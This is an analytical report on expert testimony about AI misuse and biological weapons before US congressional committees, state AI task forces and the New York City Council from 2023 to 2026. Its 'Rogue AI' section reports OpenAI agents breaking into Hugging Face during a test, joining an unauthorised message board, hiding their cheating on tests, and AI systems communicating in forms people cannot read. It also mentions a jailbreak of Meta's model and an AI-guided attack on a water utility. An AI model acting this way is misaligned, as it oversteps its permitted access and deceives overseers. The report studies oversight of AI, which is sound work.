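The mix of witnesses also varies with whether the president's party controls the House. When it did not, federal officials' share of the witnesses at legislative hearings was 2.6 percentage points lower. The share from think tanks and universities was about two points higher, and the share from within Congress, including its support agencies, was about one point higher. Officials' share was lower on issues that the president had stressed in State of the Union speeches, but differed little on other issues.

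An academic may be an adequate substitute for an official on most subjects, but officials are harder to replace on weapons, because some of the relevant research is classified and an outside academic may never have seen it. Congress held its first long series of hearings on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, when a Republican House faced a Democratic president. Officials could still brief members in private, but the witness data would not include those briefings.

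Invitations also depend on whether a committee has the staff to find suitable people. Ban and colleagues tested this using the 1995 closure of the Office of Technology Assessment. They compared changes in the two House committees that had relied on the office most (Science, and Energy and Commerce) with changes in committees that had hardly used it. In the committees that had relied on it, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities fell by at least 24% relative to the pre-closure average of 7.3% of all witnesses, even though these committees had lost their in-house experts.

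The likely reason is that committees need someone who knows which scientists to call, and Congress cut committee staff in the same year. But the affected group included only two committees, so other changes in those two after 1995 could explain part of the result.

### One-sided hearings and other formats

We can't tell from a list of employers whether the witnesses disagreed. *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity* (Lewallen, Theriault and Jones, 2020) used published summaries to code 21,830 hearings from 1971 to 2010 for disagreement. Phrases such as "objections to" or "need for" suggested a one-sided hearing, while "analysis of" or "differing views on" suggested an exploratory one. A single dissenting witness was enough for a hearing to count as exploratory, so the figures probably overstate how much disagreement Congress heard.

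They also recorded whether each hearing was mainly about a problem, about how an existing policy was working, or about a proposed solution. A hearing on AI and biological weapons could fall under science, health or defence, and those three areas differ.

| Issue area | Hearings coded | Average number of witnesses | About a proposed solution | Exploratory | Change in exploratory share, 1971–2010 |
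|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 309 | 8 | 31% | 71% | Rose |
| Health | 1,476 | 10 | 30% | 65% | Fell |
| Defence | 2,873 | 9 | 47% | 81% | Rose |
| All issues | 21,830 | 11 | 44% | 69% | Fell in 5 of the 19 areas tested, rose in 2 |

An earlier article, *Congressional dysfunction* (Lewallen, Theriault and Jones, 2016), warned that members of Congress were receiving one-sided information. The later figures support that complaint only for certain subjects, not including science. Science hearings have a different weakness, in that committees heard both sides but mostly about the problem. The share devoted to proposed solutions fell by about four percentage points with each new Congress, the steepest fall of any area. The data include only about 15 science hearings per Congress, so the exact rate of decline is uncertain, but the direction is clear enough.

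Lewallen and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when nobody at a hearing examines the proposed remedy. In 2015 a Senate committee held a hearing on a bill against human trafficking. Four senators and four campaigners spoke, all in favour of the bill, and none discussed its text in much detail. Democrats noticed only later, when the bill was due for debate, that it restricted abortion funding. The resulting fight delayed the bill and the confirmation of an attorney general, although the Senate eventually passed the bill 99–0. A hearing on bioterrorism risks the same mistake, because no witness will defend bioterrorism and the panel can easily spend its time agreeing on the threat instead of examining the remedy.

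Congress has also experimented with the format of hearings. The House's Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, which worked from 2019 to 2022, seated members of both parties together around a table with the witnesses and let them talk beyond the usual five-minute turns. By the time of one late hearing, it had held 37 public hearings and passed 171 recommendations, according to a transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives. The format may not explain this record, because the committee had equal numbers from each party and could not write bills, so its members had less to fight about. A fair test would have an ordinary committee alternate between the two formats on similar subjects.

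A writer for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has instead proposed changing who advises committees, through more hearings that aren't tied to bills and professional advisory boards that don't answer to the chair. Evidence from Ban and colleagues suggests that hearings without a bill would bring in more researchers, but the boards are untested.

### Six Senate hearings on AI

The witness data end in 2018, before Congress paid much attention to AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony. Two of the six were about journalism and election deepfakes.

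Leach first listed each witness's affiliation. She then marked passages of testimony, up to six lines long, that expressed a shared understanding of AI, and grouped them into themes. She drew on theories of how powerful groups shape what others believe to be in their interest, and looked especially for ideas that came from the industry or from older visions of technological progress.

Leach found three themes. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that his systems might one day help to cure cancer but could not do so yet. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that qualification. The second was that AI is inevitable, so trying to pause it would be futile. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that light regulation is the American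 way and that strict rules would help China.

The cancer example is the study's best evidence, because a reader can see the caveat disappear between one hearing and the next. Other examples fit less well with Leach's argument that executives supplied these ideas and senators adopted them. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that the genie could not go back into the bottle, but the Nvidia executive she quotes using the same metaphor did not testify until the third. Senators may have picked up the idea from the industry elsewhere, or it may have been common among people who followed the news in 2023.

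#### How many of the witnesses came from industry?

Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and at one point counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, although her table lists 21 participants. The industry share in the table depends on who is counted. Eight of the 21 (38%) belong only to the technology industry. Adding three people whom Leach places in both research and industry, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives 11 (52%). Adding two more who had left the industry gives 13 (62%).

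The largest figure is the least helpful because it counts two former insiders as industry voices. One of them, William Saunders, had left OpenAI when he appeared at a hearing on insiders' perspectives. Committees invite such witnesses partly because they are free to say what the company would not. Saunders learned what he knew by working in the industry, but that does not mean he served its interests.

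A more worrying feature of the list, for catastrophic misuse, is that none of the 21 witnesses represented a public health body, a biosecurity organisation or a federal agency. The only government witness was New Hampshire's secretary of state, who testified about elections.

#### The limits of one reader

Leach coded the hearings alone and reports no check by a second coder. In many studies of this kind, two people code the same passages separately and measure how often they agree. Without that step, nobody can tell whether another reader would have found the same three themes. Leach also does not report how often each theme appeared, so a few vivid passages could have too much influence on the findings.

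Leach searched fifteen hours of talk for industry-friendly assumptions, so she was likely to find some and may have passed over material that points elsewhere. None of her three themes concerns misuse, even though Dario Amodei warned this same subcommittee about biological weapons. A researcher who asked what the witnesses feared could have written a very different paper from the same transcripts. Leach's study is useful as a careful argument about how executives and senators talk, with quotations that anyone can check, but it does not establish what most of the testimony was about.

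### What state committees wrote about

Migineishvili, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, examined what expert advice produced. They found that 31 American states had set up committees or task forces on AI, and that 18 of these had published reports. They scored how thoroughly each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, including health and education, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for real discussion. Benefits scored higher than risks. On government services, for example, the 18 reports together earned 30 of a possible 36 points for benefits and 21 for risks. None of the reports mentioned risks in agriculture.

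The researchers also compared the reports with 65 documents in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks that researchers have described. Of those documents, 57% mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with only 16% of the state reports, or three of the 18. (The study's text gives 13%, which matches no whole number of reports.) The two groups were much closer on fraud and manipulation, which 40% of the documents and 44% of the reports mentioned. No state report mentioned AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones, but 48% of the documents did.

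The comparison isn't quite fair to the state committees, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge, and it doesn't establish that the committees ignored the experts. The catalogue consists of documents selected because they classify risks, whereas many of the committees were instructed to study jobs or the state's own use of AI. A state legislature may also reasonably leave biological weapons to the federal government. And the reports are old for this subject. Vermont's dates from 2020, and most of the others appeared in 2023 or 2024, when there was still little evidence that AI helped would-be attackers more than the internet did.

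Still, even half a sentence counted as a mention, and 15 of the 18 state reports had none. A legislator who relied on a typical one would not have learned of the question.

The committees' sources may partly explain this. New Jersey's task force said it wanted to include all segments of society, but of the 35 outside participants who informed its work, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and only three from civic groups. The researchers judged that in most states, industry, government and universities played a larger part than labour or community organisations.

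### The dispute over shared funders

Some critics worry that warnings about AI and biological weapons reached legislators in Washington too easily because they came from a small network of people with the same financial backers. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. Open Philanthropy also supported think tanks and researchers who advised on these risks. On this view, a legislator might get the same warning from a witness, a think-tank report and a staff member, and mistake it for three independent opinions.

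Affiliation data can't settle the matter because they don't record who funds a witness's employer, and they also miss looser ties between witnesses. Leach notes that Bengio and Stuart Russell, who testified at the same Senate hearing, had both signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A table of employers lists them only as academics at two unconnected universities. But two scientists can sign the same letter without sharing a funder, because each has looked at the evidence and become worried.

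The main reply to the criticism about money is that a foundation that fears engineered pandemics will look for people who already fear them, so its grants may not have changed anyone's mind. Few other funders were interested in the subject, and researchers with no funding would have produced less evidence. And a fellow in a congressional office works for an elected member, who can ignore the fellow's advice.

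These replies convincingly rebut the charge that the experts were bought. They address the problem of independence much less well, because a funder that picks people who are already worried biases the testimony in the same way as a company that attracts them. A member is also free to ignore a fellow's advice, but may have no other adviser on the subject.

It is sensible to ask each adviser what evidence they rely on and whether anyone outside the network has reproduced it, because neither side's motives determine whether AI can help someone make a pathogen. Disclosure would also help, since the House rule on witnesses' interests, at least as it stood in 2015, did not cover a salary from a private foundation.

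### Why a count of witnesses does not measure influence

Committees choose their witnesses, so agreement between the testimony and the resulting law may only show that the chair invited people who already supported the plan. Suppose a chair has decided to propose a licensing law for AI companies and invites four witnesses who favour one. The law passes and contains what they asked for. A researcher who counted witnesses would conclude that their testimony had succeeded, although the hearing changed nothing.

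Witness counts can also understate influence. A scientist who spends an hour with the staff member drafting a bill may affect it more than anyone on the panel, but will not appear in the data. Companies employ lobbyists to influence bills through such meetings.

Witnesses also differ in how much they influence legislators. If five executives tell senators that AI will be wonderful and a sixth describes how it might help someone make a weapon, the senators may remember only the sixth. Nor does an industry majority determine which subjects come up. New Jersey's task force drew most of its outside participants from industry, and state reports in general said almost nothing about weapons, but in the Senate the head of an AI company raised the subject.

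Comparisons between places have a similar problem. Migineishvili and colleagues cite research in which states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. The committees may have persuaded the legislators, but a legislature that intends to pass such a law is also more likely to set up a committee first.

Legislators sometimes say where their ideas came from. Ban and colleagues recount that at a hearing in September 2023, Blumenthal told the witnesses he could go through his framework for AI legislation and link its proposals to specific comments by Altman and others. Such a statement is better evidence of influence than a count of witnesses, because it identifies both the speaker and the proposal. But Blumenthal may also have been being polite to the witnesses. To check his claim, a researcher would need drafts of the framework from before and after each hearing,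 and would have to confirm that his staff hadn't already heard the same ideas elsewhere.

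## Public hearings in the United States

Between July and November 2023, three Senate subcommittees heard that AI might help someone start a pandemic. The witnesses disagreed about whether it already could, but they agreed more about what to do. One of their remedies was mandatory gene synthesis screening, which experts were still asking Congress for at the end of 2025.

### July 2023: a forecast with a date

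On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, said he wanted to use the hearing to write laws. Leach later studied the subcommittee's AI hearings.

Amodei told the senators that some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that nobody can get from Google or a textbook. Anthropic had studied the question with biosecurity experts and found that AI tools could already fill in some of those steps. But he said AI could not yet help build a weapon, according to *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023), a Reuters report carried by TRT World. Extrapolating to the systems of two to three years later, he saw a substantial risk that AI would supply all the missing pieces and let many more people carry out large-scale attacks. That forecast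 appears in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), a selection of quotations by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group.

Amodei's forecast came due between July 2025 and July 2026. Unlike most claims in this debate, it has a date, so people can go back and check it. It is still hard to judge, because he predicted only a "substantial risk" that AI would have the ability, and a risk can be real even if the event never happens.

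He recommended that new models pass rigorous safety tests before release, including some run by outsiders and by national security experts in government. Bengio wanted AI systems to be licensed, and he wanted non-profit laboratories that would bring together weapons specialists and AI researchers. Russell wanted a new agency and said systems that broke the rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons, should have to be taken off the market.

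Blumenthal told the witnesses that several of them expected the most severe biological dangers in two years, or possibly sooner. This shortened Amodei's forecast, though Blumenthal may have had the other witnesses in mind as well. Leach found that Blumenthal also dropped a caveat about AI curing cancer, so he seems to have overstated both the promises and the threats. Blumenthal also described a frightening device that might create pandemic viruses on its own, either by mistake or because people had engineered it to. This description combines misuse with loss of control, although a test for one may miss the other.

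### September 2023: a stronger claim and an unfinished experiment

Eight weeks later, on 19 September, Jeff Alstott made a stronger claim to a Senate homeland security subcommittee. Alstott, an information scientist at the research organisation RAND and a former White House official, testified that AI models could already help terrorists and other non-state actors with attacks that would cause pandemics. In his written statement, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he said this help could extend to conceiving, designing and carrying out such attacks.

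Amodei's "not yet" and Alstott's "already" may have described the same facts, since a program that fills in some of the steps helps an attacker but may still leave him far from having a weapon. Alstott also gave no baseline for comparison, such as internet search.

Maggie Hassan, the chair, pressed Alstott on the point. She recounted hearing a researcher tell senators at a closed forum the week before that his team had got Meta's AI system to give instructions for developing a biological weapon, using $800 and a few hours of work. She asked whether there was a risk and what Congress could do. Alstott said there was a risk and that researchers were still working out how large it was. RAND was comparing how quickly teams with and without AI could design a biological weapon, but the experiment was not finished and he could not discuss interim results. The exchange is in the official transcript,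 the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023).

Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had already told the senators that chatbots might matter less than people feared, because the information barrier to making dangerous pathogens was "already extremely low". He thought other measures, such as screening DNA orders, therefore probably deserved higher priority. Alstott thought information was the last barrier. He said that someone who knows how to make a nuclear bomb still has to find the fissile material, whereas in a pandemic human cells make the pathogen.

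Restricting chatbots would achieve little if Murdick was right that attackers could find the information anyway, but it could achieve a lot if Alstott was right. The disagreement mattered much less for DNA screening, which both men supported. Hassan could have asked each to answer the other, but when she turned to Murdick, she asked about funding research into AI that would be safe by design, including hardware that would not run harmful systems. He supported the research but knew of no clear way to build the hardware.

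The third witness, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, compared two biological weapons programmes to show how far the resources required had fallen. The American programme of the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, more than 500 of them highly trained scientists. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the same steps with only a handful of trained staff. But the cult's biological attacks failed, even though some of its members had formal scientific training, which suggests that an attacker needs more than information.

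Alstott left the senators with six recommendations:

1. Owners of very large computing clusters should report them to the government, secure them and check who uses them for the biggest jobs.
2. Developers of the most powerful models should protect them from theft.
3. Independent assessors should examine those models before, during and after training, and the government should be able to hold back a dangerous one.
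4. Companies and public bodies should have a legally protected way to share safety problems.
5. Suppliers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that make it, should check their customers.
6. Suppliers should screen any DNA above a set length for signs that it could cause disease.

In the written version of his statement, Alstott gave thresholds for the second and sixth proposals. The security rules could start with models that take more than 10^26 calculations to train, and the screening could start with pieces of DNA longer than 50 base pairs, the "letters" of the genetic code. He left both numbers out of his spoken statement, although anyone drafting a bill would need them.

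The witnesses' recommendations might not have helped Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, who said he understood about half of them and that even this might be an overstatement. He thought it unrealistic to expect senators to draft such a bill, and wanted to put one person or agency in charge and let them hire the experts. Alstott replied that no part of government had clear authority to deal with an AI that would predictably get millions of people killed, so Congress would have to create that authority. Romney had mentioned an agency in his opening remarks, before anyone testified, so the witnesses may only have confirmed what he already thought.

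### November 2023: gaps in an executive order

At a Senate health subcommittee's hearing on AI in medicine on 8 November, Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, named two dangers as the most serious. He said AI could make it easier to bring back viruses that are extinct or now exist only in laboratories, and to create new ones that might start a pandemic.

In *Testimony of Tom Inglesby, MD*, Inglesby (2023) wrote that people could misuse AI for these purposes "now or in the foreseeable future", a phrase broad enough to cover both Amodei's answer and Alstott's. He called the early studies that research teams had described to him "quite worrying", but did not say what was in them, so senators had to rely on his judgment.

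Nine days before the hearing, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and Inglesby reviewed it for gaps. The order required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened purchases. It did not cover other buyers because, as Inglesby understood it, the executive branch had no power over them. He asked Congress to let the health department extend the rule to every American buyer. The order also called for studies of AI and biological weapons but did not require anyone to send them to Congress, so he recommended a rapid report on whether the order went far enough.

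The third gap was that the order required companies to tell the government the results of their safety tests but did not require them to run any. It was also unclear whether anyone had the power to act if a model failed. Inglesby wanted Congress to require testing for models with serious biological risks, and to have an agency audit them and report what further powers it needed.

Testimony about gaps in the order is more useful to a member of Congress than another estimate of the danger, because anyone on the subcommittee's staff could read the order and check whether the gaps were there.

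### December 2025: the House hearing on AI and biology

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's oversight subcommittee held a hearing devoted to the subject on 17 December 2025. The chair, John Joyce, who is a physician, first described what AI could do for patients, then said the government had to keep checking whether its safeguards were adequate.

Jassi Pannu, a doctor at Inglesby's centre who had earlier worked on diagnostic tools at Google, gave the fullest account of misuse. *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD* (Pannu, 2025) distinguished two kinds of AI model. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could give would-be attackers accurate knowledge, enabling more people to mount an attack. Biological AI models, which scientists train on DNA, proteins and similar data, are mostly tools for experts. They might one day help someone design a worse pathogen than any now in circulation,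 such as a new pandemic flu or a virus that escapes vaccine immunity.

Chatbots and biological models need different safeguards. A developer can make a chatbot refuse questions about weapons, but a biological model may not work through conversation, and the same ability that lets it design a harmless virus for gene therapy could produce a dangerous one.

Pannu reported that some language models outscored expert virologists on a virology test, but that AI agents were still far from replacing a specialist in computational biology. She also said current biological models had significant limitations. Most of her results came from testing models, but a committee also needs to know what people manage to do with them.

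#### Pannu's five recommendations

She asked Congress to do five things. Two of them involve CAISI, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models.

| What Congress should do | The problem Pannu saw |
|---|---|
| Give CAISI authority to define which biological AI models pose a risk to society | No shared list of dangerous capabilities existed, and developers often released models without basic safety checks |
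| Fund CAISI to track what language models, AI agents and laboratory robots can do in biology | Companies did not have to report their safety results, and biological models and automated laboratories had received less testing than chatbots |
| Have the White House science office set rules for access to the most sensitive biological data | Anyone could obtain unprotected data anonymously and train a model on it |
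| Make sure that new federal laboratory safety rules cover germs and toxins designed by AI | Existing guidelines assumed that a researcher had chosen each genetic change |
| Pass a law on gene synthesis | Screening was voluntary for many suppliers, and a promised federal policy was overdue |

Pannu wanted CAISI to revise its definitions at least every six months. She insisted that only a narrow set of advanced biological models needed oversight. This answers the worry that Congress would restrict ordinary research, but it leaves CAISI with the difficult job of deciding which models belong in that set.

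The data proposal resembles the rules that let researchers use medical records under certain conditions. Pannu and her colleagues had drafted five levels of control, from open data to a top level for the most dangerous data. The top level would suit, for example, a comprehensive map of how genetic changes alter the behaviour of a pandemic pathogen. Scientists would work on such data inside secure computing systems. These controls can only protect unpublished data, since nobody can recall a file once people have copied it.

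The earlier witnesses did not discuss how laboratory rules apply to experiments designed by an AI model. A safety officer normally assesses an experiment by considering which genes the researcher plans to change and why. If a model proposes the design, the researcher may not know where the design's features came from. Pannu asked the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, to specify at what stage a human biosafety expert must review such a design.

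Gene synthesis screening was by then a familiar request. Alstott, Inglesby and Pannu all wanted it, but Alstott and Pannu would have put the legal duty on suppliers and on those who make or sell synthesis machines, while Inglesby would have put it on buyers. The difference matters because, by the estimate Inglesby cited, about 60% of the market was outside North America. A duty on American suppliers would cover their foreign customers but could leave Americans free to order from overseas companies that don't screen. A duty on American buyers would stop those orders, so Congress might well want both.

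More than 30 leading suppliers, most of them American, had already promised to screen voluntarily. Pannu argued that a law would stop less responsible rivals from undercutting them. She suggested that Congress put a single agency in charge, such as the Department of Commerce or the health department.

Some of Pannu's recommendations, including the levels of data control, were her own team's work. That is normal for an expert and probably why the committee invited her, but it gave members reason to ask someone else whether the levels would work.

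#### What the members asked

*O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, published by the Republican majority of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, includes three exchanges from the hearing, all with Republican members. Russ Fulcher asked which parts of President Trump's May 2025 executive order would stop AI-assisted biological threats, and what else Congress should do. Pannu answered that the order itself called on Congress to make gene synthesis screening mandatory nationwide. She added that the White House had not yet released its policies on dangerous pathogen research, and that Congress could ask where they were. In her written statement, she noted that the new screening policy had also missed its 90-day deadline, and suggested that the subcommittee call for its release.

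This was a productive question. Fulcher asked about the president's action and learned that the next step was his own chamber's.

Dan Crenshaw asked how AI could help find biosecurity risks. Another witness, Mr McKnight, whose organisation develops tools for detecting pathogens, said protein-design software could also help interpret samples and work out what an unfamiliar sequence does. Diana Harshbarger then asked him for early signs of AI-enabled misuse. He described sequencing the DNA in samples from places such as airports, and a tool that scores whether someone has engineered an organism.

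McKnight, who was describing his own organisation's tools, only partly answered the question. Sampling at an airport can find a pathogen only after somebody has made it and, most likely, released it. A high score would be evidence that a person had altered the organism, but would not show whether AI had helped. Detection would still be useful because it also works against natural outbreaks, but it comes much later than a check on a DNA order.

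#### A second argument in the same room

The two senior Democrats spent most of their opening statements on subjects other than AI. Frank Pallone, the full committee's senior Democrat, said he could not "play along" with the Republicans' alternate reality. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Pallone (2025) attacked that day's Republican health bill and the rising cost of insurance, and accused the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, of lying about vaccines. He asked why the majority could hold a hearing on "hypothetical future threats from AI" but none on the measles outbreak then under way in at least 13 states.

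Yvette Clarke, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, made the same argument in her own *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (Clarke, 2025). She said that two children and an adult had died of measles that year and that Republicans had ignored requests to call Kennedy. Democrats had proposed 23 amendments to the committee's oversight plan to commit it to scrutinising him and his department, but Republicans called them unnecessary.

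Both statements look like grandstanding as defined in Park's model. The members had written them before the witnesses spoke, and neither mentioned gene synthesis, biological AI models or anything else that a witness had proposed. But the minority does not choose the subject of a hearing, so if the chair will not hold one on measles, a Democrat who wants to talk about measles has to do it at a hearing on another subject.

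The complaint was also partly relevant to AI-assisted pandemics, because a country that has lost its outbreak specialists will cope badly with an engineered virus too. Both Democrats also criticised a new executive order that penalised states for regulating AI, and Pallone argued that the order would increase biosecurity risks. Neither disputed the danger of AI misuse, and Pallone said he had "very real concerns" about it. The parties were fighting over health policy, so this hearing is poor evidence that AI misuse itself had become a partisan issue.

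### September 2026: biotechnology again

On 16 September 2026 the House Science Committee's investigations subcommittee held a hearing on how to balance biotechnology and biosecurity in a "global race". The House Science Committee Democrats' *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* lists three witnesses: Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute, Joshua Hodges of the Hoover Institution and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University. None came from a federal agency, an AI developer or a company that makes DNA, so members could not ask a DNA supplier what screening costs.

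Gronvall, Inglesby and Pannu all belong to the same school of public health at Johns Hopkins. Johns Hopkins has worked on these questions for decades, so it would be odd for committees to avoid its experts. But members who have heard from all three should ask whether each relies on different evidence.

### Autumn 2026: two hearings on loss of control

The next two hearings were mainly about loss of control, and only a small part of each dealt with misuse. They are still useful for comparing a hearing that relied on invitations with one where the organisers threatened subpoenas.

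#### The Senate's "Rogue AI" hearing

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and AI models. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired a homeland security subcommittee, opened an investigation and wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), he asked for documents by 1 October. He held his hearing on 30 September, the day before the deadline.

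Hawley invited Altman, who declined. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. The public cannot read a transcript of those meetings, though they may have been informative.

Five outsiders testified under oath instead: Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which does similar work; Paul Ohm, a law professor; Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's hearing page, *Rogue AI* (2026), and Roll Call's report both list them.

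Painter said that about 1,200 agents had joined an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the break-in. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the agents had also spent days trying to hide their cheating on the tests. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could not read. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months", meaning that researchers had already seen it happen.

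Gaudette gave the clearest testimony on misuse. In an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system directed the attacker towards the network that controls the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said AI was saving attackers time and "lowering the barrier to entry", though not necessarily creating new kinds of attack on industrial systems. Unlike the biological testimony, this claim about uplift was based on a real incident.

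The witnesses recommended different remedies:

- Hobbhahn wanted independent testing throughout a model's development, and rules to keep its written reasoning readable.
- Ohm proposed strict liability, under which a company pays for serious harm even if nobody proves it was careless.
- Painter asked for more public reporting of capabilities and incidents.
- Gaudette wanted utilities to have a clearer federal contact during an attack.
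- Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, wanted more transparency, and a cut in the share of computing power that leading companies spend on AI research, from about half to perhaps 10%.

Some of these measures would also help against misuse. Independent testers could check AI systems for weapons knowledge while testing for deception, and a faster federal response would help a utility whether the attacker was a person or an AI system.

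Several senators worried more about falling behind China. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing closed without agreement on what to do next. Hawley had announced a liability bill the day before the hearing.

#### The New York City Council

On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council questioned AI companies directly. The speaker, Julie Menin, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to come only after the Council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). Meta had accepted in late September. The Council subpoenaed a fifth company, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which sent a letter saying that it wanted to work with the city, but did not attend. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports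 that the city responded by pursuing legal action.

Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The other three companies sent policy staff: Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Alice Friend of Google and Shane Cahill of Meta (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). All four testified under oath. Former employees also spoke, including Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon. Coxon had recently left Anthropic and thought it more likely than not that people would lose control of AI.

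The New York City Council was considering ten AI bills, whose proposals included a "kill switch", whistleblower protection and outside approval of AI systems. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that members asked about AI's potential to aid weapons development and about rogue agents.

Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk. Dwyer said she didn't know, and did not think it mattered whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, since none of these was remotely acceptable. She added that companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case that people would keep control of them. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Menin concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk, and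 Gioino (2026) reports the same in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*.

### What the oath and the subpoena added

Witnesses at both hearings testified under oath, so the oath does not distinguish the two. The Senate's homeland security committee routinely swears in its witnesses, and Alstott took the same oath in 2023 before making his claim about pandemics, though being under oath did not make the claim any better supported.

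Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a sincere forecast that turns out wrong is not perjury, and neither is an honest "I don't know". An oath is most useful for facts the witness knows firsthand, such as what a company's tests found and when its managers saw the results. An oath may also encourage vague answers, since a precise statement is easier to prove false.

Companies can limit what testimony under oath reveals by choosing who testifies. When asked in New York about researchers OpenAI had fired, allegedly for sharing information about rogue agents, Dwyer replied that she had not been involved in the decision and didn't know whether that was the reason. If her answer was truthful, she kept her oath, but the Council still needed a witness who had been involved to learn why the researchers were fired.

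The threat of a subpoena seems to have had more effect. According to Menin, it brought in three companies that would not otherwise have attended. She had an interest in saying so, but her claim is believable because an invitation from the Senate had failed to bring Altman five days earlier. The threat has limits, however, and SpaceXAI did not attend. A body that issues a subpoena may have to go to court to enforce it, and the hearing will be over long before a judge rules.

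Altman's absence was a bigger loss to the senators than SpaceXAI's was to the Council. Hawley had accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. The independent assessment by METR and another research group could not settle this. The assessors had six days on OpenAI's premises, looked mainly at one week of activity, and did not establish when the company found out. Somebody at OpenAI presumably knew, and the answer was in the company's records. A narrow question of fact like this is ideal for compelled testimony or documents.

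#### Could the companies have given a number?

Dwyer had a point about a company's own decision whether to release a model. If even a 1% chance of catastrophe is too high, the company should hold the model back without waiting to find out whether the chance is really 10%.

Legislators must decide how heavy a burden to impose. A rule that halves the risk removes ten percentage points if the risk is 20%, but only half a point if it is 1%. At the higher risk, the rule does twenty times as much good and would justify a far greater burden. Legislators therefore need to estimate the risk even if they agree that every possible level is unacceptable.

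But nobody could have reliably answered the question as Menin put it, because she did not specify a catastrophe, a time period or which safeguards to assume. Misuse and loss of control would need separate estimates, and Dwyer's reply about human control suggests that she was thinking only of loss of control. If one of the companies had confidently answered "3%", it would have sounded more cooperative, but the Council would have learned almost nothing.

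Former employees were more willing to give probabilities. Coxon told the Council that loss of control was more likely than not, and Kokotajlo had told the Senate that there was about a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. Neither estimate concerned misuse, and members could not compare the two because they were for different events.

Most of the detailed testimony about misuse came from people who had accepted an invitation. Amodei, Alstott, Inglesby and Pannu all described how AI might help an attacker, and each recommended steps Congress could take. This doesn't prove that compelling witnesses works badly, because willing witnesses usually have something they want to say, and the Council's hearing was mostly about a different danger.

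A subpoena would be more useful for getting test results. A committee worried about biological weapons could order a company to hand over its figures on how much further novices got with its latest model than with the internet alone. If the company never ran the test, that would also be worth having on the record.

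## The tests behind the testimony

The first randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology appeared in February 2026, two and a half years after senators first heard that AI might soon help people make biological weapons. Until then, witnesses had to rely on experts' attempts to get dangerous help from AI models, knowledge tests of the models, and exercises in which people wrote plans that nobody carried out. Only some of these methods measure uplift, and none closely resembles a real attack.

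| Design | What it measures | Distance from a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming: specialists try to get dangerous help from a model | What a skilled questioner can extract | Far. Specialists can tell good answers from bad ones, and nobody does any laboratory work |
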